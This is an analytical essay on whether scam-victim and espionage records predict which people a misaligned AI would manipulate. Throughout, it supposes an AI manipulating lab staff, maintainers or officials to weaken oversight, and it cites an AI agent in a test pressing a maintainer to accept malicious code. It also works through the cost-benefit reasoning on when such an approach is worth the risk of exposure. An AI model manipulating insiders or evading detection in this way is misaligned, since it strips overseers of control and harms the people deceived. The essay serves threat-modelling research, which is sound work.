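# Fraud Victims and People with Access as Targets of AI Manipulation

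## Why might evidence about scam victims mislead about AI manipulation?

AI manipulation is an AI system's attempt to win a person's cooperation through deception, pressure, payment or persuasion. Researchers worry about it most in misaligned AIs, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Such a system might depend on people to lift the limits on what it can do. Real cases are still few, so writers often reason from online fraud, where strangers have talked many people out of their savings. This evidence might mislead because a scammer and a misaligned AI would usually target different people.

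ABC15's *An 87-year-old Mesa woman lost $500,000 to an online romance scammer* describes an Arizona widow who met a man on social media shortly after her husband died. He spent seven months building her trust and directed her to cryptocurrency machines in nearby shops. Eventually she withdrew a cashier's check for $500,000 and sent it to him. Her bank tried to stop her, but she would not listen.

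Jason Saayman maintains axios, a free software package that other programs use to exchange data over the web, and can publish new versions of it. Attackers posing as a company founder drew him into a convincing online workspace and then a video meeting, where he installed what he thought was a missing update. The program gave them control of his computer and the credentials they used to release a malicious version of axios at the end of March 2026. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Saayman's account, in which he wrote that the attackers had tailored the whole process "specifically to me". The Hacker News (2026) attributed the operation to a North Korean group.

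For the man who deceived the widow, half a million dollars from anyone else would have been just as good. Saayman's attackers had very few people to choose from because they wanted his access, meaning what a person can do, reveal or approve because of their position. A person whose job gives them trusted access to systems, information or decisions is called an insider, and the term can easily include someone who maintains public software without an employer.

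### Why researchers turn to scams

Romance scams are well-documented cases of strangers building trust over months through text alone. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, work through the same channel. For *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, Linderman (2026) followed Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American, for a year and drew on her messages with a scammer. Booth had recently divorced and had just lost her job when a supposed paratrooper wrote to her on a dating site. Over 237 days and 10,449 messages, she sent him more than $90,000. They never met or spoke by phone. Americans reported losing $1.3 billion to romance scams in the year before Linderman's article.

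The case is useful for thinking about AI because the usual safeguards did so little. Booth's friends and sisters warned her. She found the man's photographs on another person's page. In April 2025 she drove to an address he had once given her and met a second woman who believed she was his partner. Booth was still sending money in August. By then she had given up her rented home because of his promises, so if she stopped believing him, she would have to face all of that at once.

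Scam work also lends itself to automation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these schemes. In one division of about 300 staff that they mapped, 87% of the workers only made first contact and built trust, largely from scripts. The researchers then had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, both presented as human, one of which was a language model. Participants complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human operator's. This result makes it hard to argue that building this kind of trust requires a human, though the trial was small and short, and no participant had a professional duty to refuse.

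Scams are good evidence that text can move people to act against their own interests, sometimes even after they have noticed the deception, but much weaker evidence about which people it can move. The syndicates that Gressel and colleagues describe screen people early for money and openness to manipulation and drop those who seem unpromising, so the victims in the records are the people who remained. A scammer can drop people this way because one person's money is as good as another's. In June 2026 a federal court in Tacoma sentenced a man to five years in prison for a romance scam that, according to KIRO 7's *It ruined lives* (2026), took $3.5 million from eight victims over 15 years. He needed only eight people out of everyone he could reach online, and they didn't have to hold any particular job.

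Scammers can approach many people until they find one they can deceive, but a misaligned AI that needed one specific change approved would have to manipulate someone with the authority to approve it.

### The people a misaligned AI might need

Where those people work depends on the system's goal. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) names leading AI laboratories, the military and critical infrastructure as places where an AI's influence on human decisions would be especially dangerous. Its five scenarios are all set in the laboratories, and the eight experts surveyed for the paper disagreed widely about which scenario carried the most risk. Software maintainers and civilian officials are also possible targets.

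Staff at AI developers have the most direct influence over an AI system. They train and test it, decide which tools and permissions it gets, monitor what it does, and guard its weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A manipulated employee could relax a restriction or interpret a worrying test result favourably. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue that a misaligned AI working inside the company that built it might manipulate employees to undermine their oversight, although they thought the models available at the time were unlikely to manage an advanced attempt.

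A scammer has to get a stranger to reply, but these employees already give their company's AI system their attention for much of the working day and have good reason to rely on its answers.

Infrastructure operators run the data centres, power supplies and networks that an AI system and everybody else depend on. They could provide computing capacity or leave something running that they ought to shut down. The military equivalent is the officer or contractor who decides how far a weapon or planning system may act on its own.

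A single release from a maintainer of widely used software, such as Saayman, can reach a very large number of machines. Maintainers are also easy to find, since public projects usually show who publishes them. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code.

Officials who authorise or regulate rarely work with the machines directly. They could grant a permission, weaken a standard or decline to open an inquiry. Their decisions tend to be slow and to involve several people, so one official's cooperation may be less useful than it looks from the outside.

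Each of these classes is large, but it may contain very few people who can do a particular thing in a particular week. The comparison with scams depends on that smaller number.

### Whether it would need insiders at all

One can reasonably argue that the question is irrelevant, because a capable AI system could get what it needed without winning over anyone in a trusted position.

An AI might hire ordinary people, or use them without their knowledge. Scammers already do the latter. The woman Booth met in April 2025 had been depositing money into another account on the man's instructions, including $11,500 from Booth. She had no special access and did not know what she was part of. Couriers, account holders and people willing to run errands are plentiful, so evidence from scams applies fairly well to this kind of help. But ordinary people do not have the authority to approve, for example,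 a change to an AI developer's monitoring system.

A technical break-in would avoid people altogether. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI systems might develop weapons without human workers who could raise the alarm, or hack into military systems and take control of them. The consent of engineers and soldiers would no longer matter if machines could do their work. However, the paper is about human plotters, specifically chief executives or government officials who can demand exclusive use of the most capable systems. A misaligned AI would first have to acquire comparable access, and an engineer's or official's cooperation might matter at that stage. The axios case also suggests that technical skill does not make people irrelevant, since attackers who could write working malware still chose to stage a meeting for one man. A single case cannot settle which route is easier, and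 break-ins will become relatively easier if AI systems improve at them faster than defenders improve at stopping them.

An AI system might also work more slowly, by slightly shifting the opinions of millions of people. This could lead to laxer laws or a friendlier regulator without the system ever approaching a regulator. Levy and colleagues accept that the general public is an important target over longer periods, but leave its study to social scientists. Research on political persuasion would be a better guide to this kind of influence than research on fraud, because the people targeted don't have to hand over money or break rules.

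An AI system may also have some access of its own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an AI that schemes against its operators with a human insider, and notes that the risk can involve AI and people working together, whether or not the people realise it. An AI agent with permission to edit code can do so without a programmer, but it may still need a person to review the edit or grant further permissions.

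Even with these other routes, insiders still matter, but only in cases where an act requires a human decision, where a break-in would be harder or more conspicuous, and where waiting for public opinion to change would take too long. Evidence about human gullibility cannot establish how common such cases are, because that depends largely on how companies and governments arrange their approvals.

### Three quantities that the scam record runs together

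When a misaligned AI does need an insider, the comparison with scam victims depends on how likely the insider is to comply, how useful their compliance would be, and what happens if they refuse.

Susceptibility is the probability that a given person complies with a given manipulative approach, meaning one attempt to win their cooperation by deception, pressure, payment or persuasion. It varies with the approach and the moment as well as the person. The widow in Mesa had just lost her husband. Booth had lost her marriage and her job. Saayman was in a meeting with people waiting for him, and Willison, an experienced programmer, admits that in such moments he clicks "yes" as fast as he can to avoid being late. Fraud victims and people with access also overlap as groups. One woman whom AARP interviewed about romance scams had served eight years as an Air Force intelligence officer.

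Susceptibility is easy to confuse with yield, the share of approaches that succeed, but yield also depends on whom the attacker approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 990 have a 0.1% chance of complying with a certain approach and ten have a 50% chance. An attacker who approaches everybody can expect a yield of about 0.6%, while one who approaches only the ten can expect 50%. Now suppose that only three of the 1,000 can approve the change the attacker wants, and that authority is unrelated to susceptibility. The chance that at least one of the three is among the ten is about 3%. An attacker who needs one of those three therefore gains little from a scammer's skill at finding susceptible people.

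Scam results may also understate what a well-prepared approach to one person would achieve, because scammers limit the effort they put into each target. The requests differ too. Booth had to keep deciding to pay despite growing evidence that she should not, whereas Saayman had to install one item that looked routine, and no one asked him to betray his project. An approach that disguises the harmful act may need much less trust than a romance scam, and may not take months of conversation.

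In fraud, a victim's worth is the money they can be persuaded to hand over, and nothing really corresponds to the worth of a person's access. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacks requiring effort for each target are worthwhile only when value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Access is certainly concentrated. It is visible for a software maintainer or a senior official, but much less so for an engineer whose permissions appear only in a company's internal records. High worth can justify a great deal of effort against someone who is not very susceptible, so the widow's greater vulnerability, if she is more vulnerable than an engineer, does not make her the more likely target.

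A failed approach can also have worse consequences for an AI than for a scammer. A scammer mostly loses time; *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats people who are attacked and yield nothing as the scammer's false positives. An engineer who sees through an AI's approach may report it, which could lead a company to restrict or withdraw the AI system. Even without a report, as Levy and colleagues note, a poor argument from an AI may leave the person overseeing it more alert.

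How susceptible a target must be depends on how much the attacker would lose by failing. Let *s* be the person's susceptibility (the chance that the approach succeeds), *V* the value of success to the attacker and *C* the loss from failure, and ignore the effort of making the approach. The approach is worth making when *sV* is greater than (1 − *s*)*C*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*). If the loss from failure is a hundredth of the gain from success, a susceptibility of 1% is enough. If the loss equals the gain, susceptibility must be above 50%. A misaligned AI might misjudge these quantities or care little about discovery, and so could make approaches that don't meet this condition.

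People who refuse can also report the approach, which may stop the attacker from trying anyone else. Suppose an attacker approaches ten people one at a time, each of whom could perform the necessary act and has a 5% chance of complying. If nobody who refuses reports the approach, the chance that at least one person complies is about 40%. If half of those who refuse report it, and the first report stops the attempt, the chance falls below 10%, even though each person is as easy to fool as before.

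## How do scams select their victims, and who loses money?

When a target refuses, the scammer loses little except time. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, built his 2012 model around that lost time. The model helps explain why the people in fraud statistics are a poor sample of the people a scam could deceive.

### The cost of pursuing the wrong people

Herley divides a population into viable targets, who would pay if the scammer pursued them, and everyone else. Pursuing a viable target brings a net gain of *G*. Pursuing anyone else costs *C*, mostly the labour of corresponding with someone who never pays. The density, *d*, is the share of viable targets in the population.

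The scammer cannot know for certain who is viable but may know where people live, where they work or which accounts they hold, and can use this to rank them. The scammer then pursues everyone above some cut-off. Let *t* be the share of viable targets above the cut-off (the true-positive rate) and *f* the share of other people above it (the false-positive rate). The expected return, per head of the whole population, is

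*d·t·G* − (1 − *d*)·*f·C*

The first part is the gain from viable targets, and the second is the labour wasted on everybody else.

A scammer who pursues the whole population has *t* and *f* both equal to 1, and makes money only if *d* is greater than the break-even density, *C*/(*G* + *C*). This condition has the same form as the one for approaching a single insider, except that *C* now stands for wasted labour instead of the consequences of failure, such as exposure.

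Suppose that a viable target is worth $2,000 and a wasted pursuit costs $20. A scammer who pursues everyone then breaks even when about 1% of people are viable (20/2,020). Among 10,000 people of whom 1% are viable, pursuing everyone brings in $200,000 from 100 people and wastes $198,000 on the other 9,900. If only 0.5% are viable, the same effort loses $99,000. But a scammer who could pick out half of those 50 viable targets, while pursuing only 1% of the other people, would make about $48,000. The scammer would not contact the remaining 25 viable targets again, although they would have paid.

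Viability depends on the scheme. Herley notes that rich people are not necessarily viable, because the scammer also has to get the money out of them, and he suggests that senior executives might be viable targets for elaborate industrial espionage. Past behaviour can also help scammers rank targets. Herley expects people who have fallen for one scam to be more likely to fall for an offer to recover what they lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 10,516 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about such recovery scams.

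### When viable targets are rare

Lowering the cut-off catches more viable targets, but it also lets in more people who will waste the scammer's time. It pays to keep lowering it until the next few people cost as much as they bring in. A small rise in *t*, written Δ*t*, earns *d·G·*Δ*t* per head, and the accompanying rise in *f* costs (1 − *d*)·*C·*Δ*f*. Setting the two equal gives the best place to stop:

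Δ*t*/Δ*f* = ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*C*/*G*)

When the density *d* falls, the right-hand side rises, so each additional non-viable person has to come with more viable ones. To achieve this, the scammer has to raise the cut-off and concentrate on the most promising people. The number of victims therefore falls both because there are fewer viable targets and because the scammer pursues a smaller share of them.

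Herley models a scammer who, given a random viable target and a random non-viable one, can pick out the viable one 90% of the time. Each success earns nine times what a failure costs. When 10% of people are viable targets, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of them and 18% of everyone else. When only 1% are viable, those figures fall to 34% and 1.3%. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

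The effect is stronger at lower densities of viable targets. If one success covers the cost of 100 failures and the density drops from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the number of victims falls about 1,000-fold. Even at one in 100,000, a population of 200 million would contain 2,000 viable targets, but Herley calculates that this scammer could profitably find only a handful of them.

Better ranking would help, but a scammer learns to rank people by comparing those who paid with those who did not, and when viable victims are rare, hardly anyone has paid. Luck also matters. If a success is worth 1,000 failures and the scammer uses the cut-off that is most profitable in the long run, Herley finds a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts produce no victim. At $20 an attempt, a scammer with $10,000 would have a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Small operations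 therefore have a reason to be choosier than the basic model implies.

Few people may fall victim to scams even if everyone is vulnerable, provided that people are vulnerable to different scams and scammers cannot easily tell who is vulnerable to which. Herley imagines 10,000 scams, each of which would work on a different one in 10,000 people, so that everybody would fall for one of them. If one success makes up for 20 failures, and scammers can rank people only as well as in the earlier example, the most profitable strategy would still make victims of fewer than 1% of the population.

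### Why an implausible opening might pay

The scam Herley studied begins with an email about a fortune stuck in West Africa. The sender needs help moving the money abroad and asks the recipient to pay fees first. In a collection of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country, even though Google was by then suggesting "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria". The scammers could presumably have named a different place, since the fortune was invented anyway.

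Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but dealing with replies takes much more work, so the scammer wants replies only from people who will eventually pay. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then backs out after consulting a relative is worse for the scammer than someone who deletes the first message. Because the scammer can't tell in advance who is gullible, he writes an opening that most people will find ridiculous, so that mainly gullible people reply.

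The earlier figures of $2,000 and $20 show how this could work, using invented reply rates. Suppose a scammer emails ten million people, of whom 1,000, or one in 10,000, are viable targets. A believable message draws replies from 600 of them and from 1% of everyone else, about 100,000 people. The scammer makes $1.2 million from the viable targets but spends about $2 million of labour on the others. A ridiculous message draws replies from only 300 viable targets and about 1,000 other people, which leaves a profit of about $580,000. Viable targets make up about 0.6% of those who reply to the believable message, which is below the break-even density, and about 23% of those who reply to the ridiculous one.

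In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (Cognition and Culture), Radu Umbres objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Herley counted the emails scammers send, but a common email may not be profitable. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian messages and earn very little from them, while a few better scammers make more with other stories.

Umbres also offers simpler explanations. The first successful scammers may have been Nigerians whose friends and relatives copied them, which would also explain why neighbouring countries appear in Herley's data. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, and a scammer at home can more easily arrange an office, documents and a friend to play the minister. Nigeria's reputation for oil wealth and corruption also suits the story. Umbres suggests looking for scammers who falsely claim to be in Nigeria. They would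 find such visits harder to arrange, and would have no obvious reason to make the claim except to screen their replies. He concedes that even this would have other possible explanations.

This is a good objection to Herley's account of the emails, but it weakens the break-even calculation much less, because that would hold for any scammer who has to work on people before knowing whether they will pay. The early screening that Gressel and colleagues found in the compounds is better evidence that real scammers ration their labour.

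Scams can screen victims in this way without an absurd first message. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams in which the scammer makes contact through a text message, an advertisement, social media or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a messaging service. The victim joins an investment group, sends some money and sees fake profits, which encourage larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees. A sceptical person could leave at any of these stages, and the scammer spends the most time on those who stay. Many of them accepted an offer that looked reasonable at first, so the gullibility that Herley attributes to people who answer Nigerian emails may not apply to fraud victims in general.

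### What the figures by age show

People tend to imagine scam victims as elderly, lonely, greedy or in distress. Researchers can use the large American complaint collections to test the assumption about age.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints, more than any other age group, and reported losing $7.7 billion. People in their twenties filed 112,069 and reported losing $563 million. The average reported loss per complaint was therefore about $38,500 in the older group and $5,000 in the younger one.

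These numbers support the stereotype less strongly than they appear to, because the oldest group covers everyone aged 60 and over, while most of the others cover ten years each. More than a fifth of the complaints are not in any age group. The FBI also does not adjust the figures for the number of people in each age group.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, makes that adjustment and gets a different result. In fraud reports that consumers filed in 2024, FTC (2025) found that people aged 60 and over reported losing money at a lower rate than people aged 18 to 59. The older group was much more likely than the younger one to report a fraud in which they had lost no money, and about 74% of their reports were of this kind. Orrick (2026), a law firm's summary of a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report, similarly states that people in their twenties lose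 money to fraud more often than people in their seventies, who lose more when it happens.

The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding a loss, more likely to report an unsuccessful attempt, or both. Complaints alone cannot settle this, because older people might also receive more fraudulent phone calls. They could then file more reports of every kind and still be harder to deceive on each call.

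Reported losses rise with age. AARP, using the FTC's figures for 2024, gives a median reported loss of about $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for people in their seventies, and $1,650 for people aged 80 and over. AARP attributes the increase partly to older people having more to lose. The size of a loss is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone was deceived, since a person with little money can lose all of it and still report a small loss.

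The medians are also far below the FBI's average of $38,500, because a few very large losses raise the average. Among older people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, only 5% had lost more than $100,000, but those 5,125 reports accounted for 68% of the money. The headline totals therefore mostly reflect this small group and are a poor guide to the typical older victim.

The effect of age also varies widely between schemes. The table shows how many complaints each age group made to the FBI in 2025.

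| Type of complaint | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 26,963 | 15,866 | 11,279 | 7,841 | 9,111 |
| Employment fraud | 4,555 | 5,025 | 4,524 | 3,671 | 2,853 |
| Investment fraud | 6,102 | 10,996 | 13,737 | 12,773 | 16,926 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 1,886 | 2,501 | 3,010 | 3,745 | 10,188 |
| Fake technical support | 3,045 | 4,864 | 5,182 | 5,512 | 21,333 |

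Many of the extortion complaints concern sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images. People in their twenties filed more of those complaints than any other age group. Employment fraud targets people who are looking for work. In fake technical support scams, a caller or a pop-up warns of a problem with the victim's computer. The FTC found that people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to these scams.

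The FBI's romance figures are harder to interpret because the category also includes calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble, which by their nature go to older people. The FTC counts romance scams separately and adjusts for population. It still found people aged 60 and over 39% more likely than younger adults to report a loss, though this gap is much smaller than in the raw numbers.

The two agencies appear to disagree about investment fraud. People aged 60 and over made the most complaints to the FBI, but the FTC found them much less likely than younger adults to report a loss. Much of this difference is probably because the FBI's top age group covers a wide range of ages, although the agencies also collect different complaints and cover different years. In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over also lost the most money of any age group to investment fraud, about $3.5 billion. They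 lost about $208,000 on average, compared with about $27,000 for people in their twenties.

A person's age does not help predict whether they will comply with a scam unless we also know which scam it is.

### Loneliness, greed and distress

The FBI sorts complaints by age, state, type of crime and means of payment, but not by whether the victim was lonely or had just lost a job, so its figures are little help in testing the rest of the stereotype.

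*Do You Love Me?* (2018), by the psychologist Monica Whitty, compared romance-scam victims with people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing fraud. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women. They scored higher on impulsiveness, particularly on acting rashly under strong emotion and seeking new sensations, and they had a more addictive disposition.

A good education therefore does not seem to protect people from this kind of scam. Impulsiveness is a more plausible weakness, since romance scammers often demand money for a sudden emergency. But this comparison starts with people who have already been deceived, so it cannot show how many impulsive people received the same messages and ignored them. A long and humiliating fraud might also change how people answer questions about their character.

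Investment fraud victims fit the stereotype even less well. The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) compared known victims with non-victims and found that the victims scored higher on financial literacy questions. People who know about investments are more likely to have money to invest and to listen to a proposal, and they may trust their own judgement of it. Investment scams caused about half of the losses consumers reported to the FTC in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, so much of the reported money was lost to a type of scam that selects for people with savings and some interest in finance.

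Studies of known victims have their own bias, because they include only frauds that somebody noticed. People who understand investments may be quicker to notice a fraudulent one and better able to document it, which could explain some of the difference in financial literacy between known victims and other people. The difference is still evidence against the idea that investment scams work mainly on people who know little about finance, but it doesn't establish that financial knowledge makes people easier to cheat.

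Many scams offer the victim no gain, so greed doesn't explain scams in general. The FTC describes scammers who pose as a bank, warn that an account is at risk and persuade the customer to move the money somewhere "safe". Business impersonation, which includes this scheme, caused the second-largest total losses among older people in 2024. In December of that year, one older person called a supposed Microsoft help desk after seeing a pop-up, and was told that there was an unauthorised transaction on their account. The person wired $49,500 to a fraudulent account, but reported it quickly enough for the FBI's recovery team and the receiving bank to freeze the full sum. This victim was trying to protect their money, and the same concern for security would be a good quality in a system administrator.

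There is less evidence on loneliness and recent misfortune. Losses like those of the Mesa widow and Booth could make an attentive stranger more welcome, and the 2006 investment study found that victims reported more difficulty from negative life events than non-victims did. But bereavement, divorce and unemployment are common, and most people who go through them do not send their savings to a stranger. Journalists may also prefer to write about cases in which misfortune makes the victim's behaviour understandable.

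Timing could also matter because someone who has just separated may join a dating site, and someone who has just lost a job may answer job advertisements. Both would then meet more scammers, whether or not they had become easier to deceive. To distinguish greater exposure from greater susceptibility, researchers would need to record who was approached and refused, which fraud studies can rarely do.

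### How much fraud goes unreported

The complaint figures cover only the minority of victims who report to an official body. The FTC cites an analysis of several of its surveys in which 4.8% of people who had experienced a mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Most of the frauds in these surveys involved small sums, so the rate may be quite different among people who lose their savings.

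Estimates of the true cost of fraud vary widely because nobody knows how much goes unreported. People aged 60 and over reported losing almost $2.4 billion to the FTC in 2024, but the agency estimated their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. For all ages together, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report, as summarised by Orrick, suggests that the true cost could be six or seven times what people report to federal agencies.

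Reporting rates differ between groups, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the FTC's reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with less than 3% for people between 20 and 59. In the reports filed by someone else, the median loss for the oldest group was $6,000, compared with $1,650 across all of that group's reports. A daughter who finds a large transfer in her father's bank statements may report it, but she probably won't see smaller ones, and a 35-year-old victim often has nobody looking through their statements. This makes very old people with large losses more visible than other victims.

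The FBI notes that shame, fear and confusion often keep people from reporting sextortion, yet people in their twenties still file more complaints about it than any other age group. An employee with trusted access to a company's systems might have another reason to stay silent, because admitting they were deceived could get them fired. If so, complaint figures would understate how often these employees give in to manipulation.

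Annual totals are also an unreliable guide to whether people are becoming more gullible. The FTC recorded about $16 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, about 25% more than in 2024 and the highest figure so far. Losses had also risen by about a quarter in 2024, when, according to the FTC, the number of fraud reports stayed roughly stable but the share that involved a loss rose from 27% to 38%. More people may have given in, scammers may have become better at choosing targets, or fewer people may have reported attempts that failed.

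### From complaints back to susceptibility

To get from complaints to susceptibility, one would have to know how many people a scheme reached and how many of its victims reported it. The expected number of complaints from a group is

people in the group × chance that the scheme reaches them × susceptibility once reached × chance that a victim reports

Complaint counts can make one group look more gullible than another even when both are equally susceptible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam reaches 20% of retired people and 5% of working people, and that each person it reaches has a 1% chance of paying. If 10% of the retired victims and 5% of the working victims report their loss, a million retired people would produce 200 complaints and a million working people would produce 25. An analyst who saw only the complaints might conclude that retired people were eight times as gullible.

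The term for susceptibility covers only whether a person would pay in response to one offer, made with the limited effort that scammers can put into each person. Somebody who believes every word but has no savings is a false positive in Herley's model and does not appear among the losses, although their lack of money would not matter to an attacker who wanted access.

Scammers also have no reason to find out whether they could have deceived the people they drop. If a software engineer ignores an email about a stranded fortune, the scammer has no reason to try again with a convincing security warning or an invitation to a meeting about the engineer's own project. The engineer may have excellent judgement, or may never have received a convincing scam.

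## How often are people with access recruited as spies?

Intelligence services can spend months trying to recruit one engineer or official, because they may not be able to get that person's access from anyone else. Espionage is therefore a closer precedent than fraud for an AI that needs a particular insider. Services seldom publish their successes and failures, but American researchers have spent decades collecting the public records of spies who were caught.

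### What the American record contains

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, part of the US Department of Defense, keeps a database of Americans who spied against their own country. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Katherine Herbig (2017) analyses the 209 people in the database as of 2015. Researchers had coded each case, mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. The database also includes people who were not convicted, such as those who defected, died before trial or received immunity, as long as there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

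Herbig divides the 209 people into three groups by when they began spying. She also separates volunteers, who offered secrets unasked, from recruits, who were asked by an intelligence service, a friend or a relative.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruits of a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
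| Recruits of a friend | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Recruits of a relative | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown whether volunteer or recruit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Held no security clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Aged 40 or over | 16 | 18 | 34 |

Since 1990, 39 spies are known to have volunteered and 27 to have been recruited. Foreign services recruited 16 of these 66 people, or about a quarter. Most of the others either needed no persuading or were asked by somebody they already trusted. An AI could benefit from volunteers too, but their cases provide little evidence of how well people resist recruitment.

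The one-quarter figure may understate how much recruiting foreign services did, because a service can also recruit someone through a friend. Herbig describes a graduate student, already a Cuban agent, who befriended a fellow student and recruited her. The recruit later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba.

In the latest group, 43% of the spies had no security clearance, the permission to see classified information that the government grants after a background check. They included a truck driver, a taekwondo instructor and a clerk in a pizza parlour. Across all three periods, 62 people had no clearance when they began spying. Of these, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information and 10 relied on what they remembered from earlier access. Another 16 passed on information that was not classified, which can still be a crime when someone does it secretly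 for a foreign government.

The latest group was older than the earlier ones. Just over half were at least 40 when they began, compared with about a quarter in each earlier period. They also seem to have been well educated. Herbig knew the education of only 40 of the 67, but 24 of those had at least 16 years of schooling, roughly enough for a bachelor's degree. Nearly half of the other 27 were naturalised citizens who may have studied abroad.

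A 45-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to have a job with secrets worth selling, and many such jobs require a degree. Older or better-educated people could therefore be overrepresented among recruited spies without being easier to recruit. As with fraud complaints, comparing susceptibility by age would require the ages of everyone recruiters approached, including those who refused.

### A rough annual rate

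Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, 37 held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year over 26 years. Calculating what share of clearance holders this represents requires knowing how many people held clearances each year, and the government has counted them regularly only in recent years. The 2012 total of 4.9 million was only the third official count covering the whole government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, so no matching series exists for the 1990s or most of the 2000s.

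The number of people with security clearances peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to about 4.25 million in 2015, the Federation reported in *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. It was almost the same in October 2019, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 4,243,937 people for its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). About 1.3 million of them had approval but were not using it, which left 2,949,756 with access to classified information.

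If 4.2 million is a fair average for the number of clearance holders over the whole period, about one in three million became a known spy each year. Counting only people with actual access raises the rate to about one in two million. Over a 30-year career, these rates come to roughly one person in 100,000 and one in 70,000.

People with a Top Secret clearance became known spies at about five times the rate of people with the lower Secret clearance. Of the 37, 26 held a Top Secret clearance, which is one new spy a year among the 1.4 million people who held one in 2019. The other 11 held a Secret clearance, which is about one every two and a half years among 2.9 million people. Top Secret holders have more valuable secrets to sell, and both foreign recruiters and American investigators probably pay them more attention. They may also be easier to corrupt.

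The rate is even lower for people recruited by foreign services. Even if all 16 people recruited since 1990 had held clearances, that would be about one case a year for every seven million clearance holders. The true rate is probably lower, because many people in the group had no clearance.

The number of new spies with clearances also varied over time, averaging about 1.5 a year from 1947 to 1979, five a year in the 1980s and 1.4 a year after that. The rise and fall seem unlikely to reflect changes in how corruptible Americans were. Herbig attributes much of the rise to young servicemen who offered secrets for money and often failed to deliver any. In the 1980s, 39% of all the spies in the database were caught before they could pass anything on, compared with 9% in the earlier period.

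### Why this is not susceptibility

The database contains only spies who have been discovered. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly other cases that the authorities have not made public, and more that nobody has uncovered. Discovery can also take decades. The student who recruited her classmate for Cuba joined in 1983, but the public did not learn of her spying until 2013. Someone who began in 2005 could likewise stay hidden until the 2030s.

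This delay means a recent sample is most likely to miss long spying careers, which complicates a trend that Herbig finds heartening. The share of people who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the latest. But anyone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by the end of 2015, and some people who began in the 1990s or 2000s may have continued undetected.

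Volunteers may also be easier to catch than recruits. In the latest group, 13 people began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though newspapers have widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of likely embassies and tries to tap their telephones. An intelligence service that chooses its own recruit can arrange a safer meeting and teach the person how to avoid attention. If recruits are harder to catch, they make up a larger share of all spies than of those in the database.

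Espionage would be common only if very many spies went undetected. Even if only one in ten spies ever became known, about one clearance holder in 300,000 would begin spying each year. Nobody knows whether the true share is higher or lower than one in ten.

Some of the known cases had little to do with foreign recruitment. Seven people in the latest group leaked classified information, usually to journalists. Leakers with clearances count toward the annual rate even if no foreign service ever contacted them. Herbig classes another four people solely as violators of export controls and 11 solely as agents of a foreign government, an offence that can involve collecting public information or watching immigrant communities.

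The database leaves out people who did not know what they were doing, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with AI. Its criteria require evidence of espionage or an intention to commit it. They would not normally cover an official who innocently did a favour for a disguised recruiter, or someone like Saayman, who thought he was installing an update. A misaligned AI might prefer this kind of help because the person does not have to accept that they are betraying anyone.

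As with fraud complaints, even a complete record of successful recruitments would not show how susceptible people are unless we also knew how many were approached. Herbig's counts include only known recruitments by foreign intelligence services, about 0.6 a year since 1990. The table shows the yield, or share of approaches that succeed, that this rate would imply for different invented numbers of approaches.

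| Approaches a year | Yield if every success becomes known | Yield if one success in ten becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.06% |

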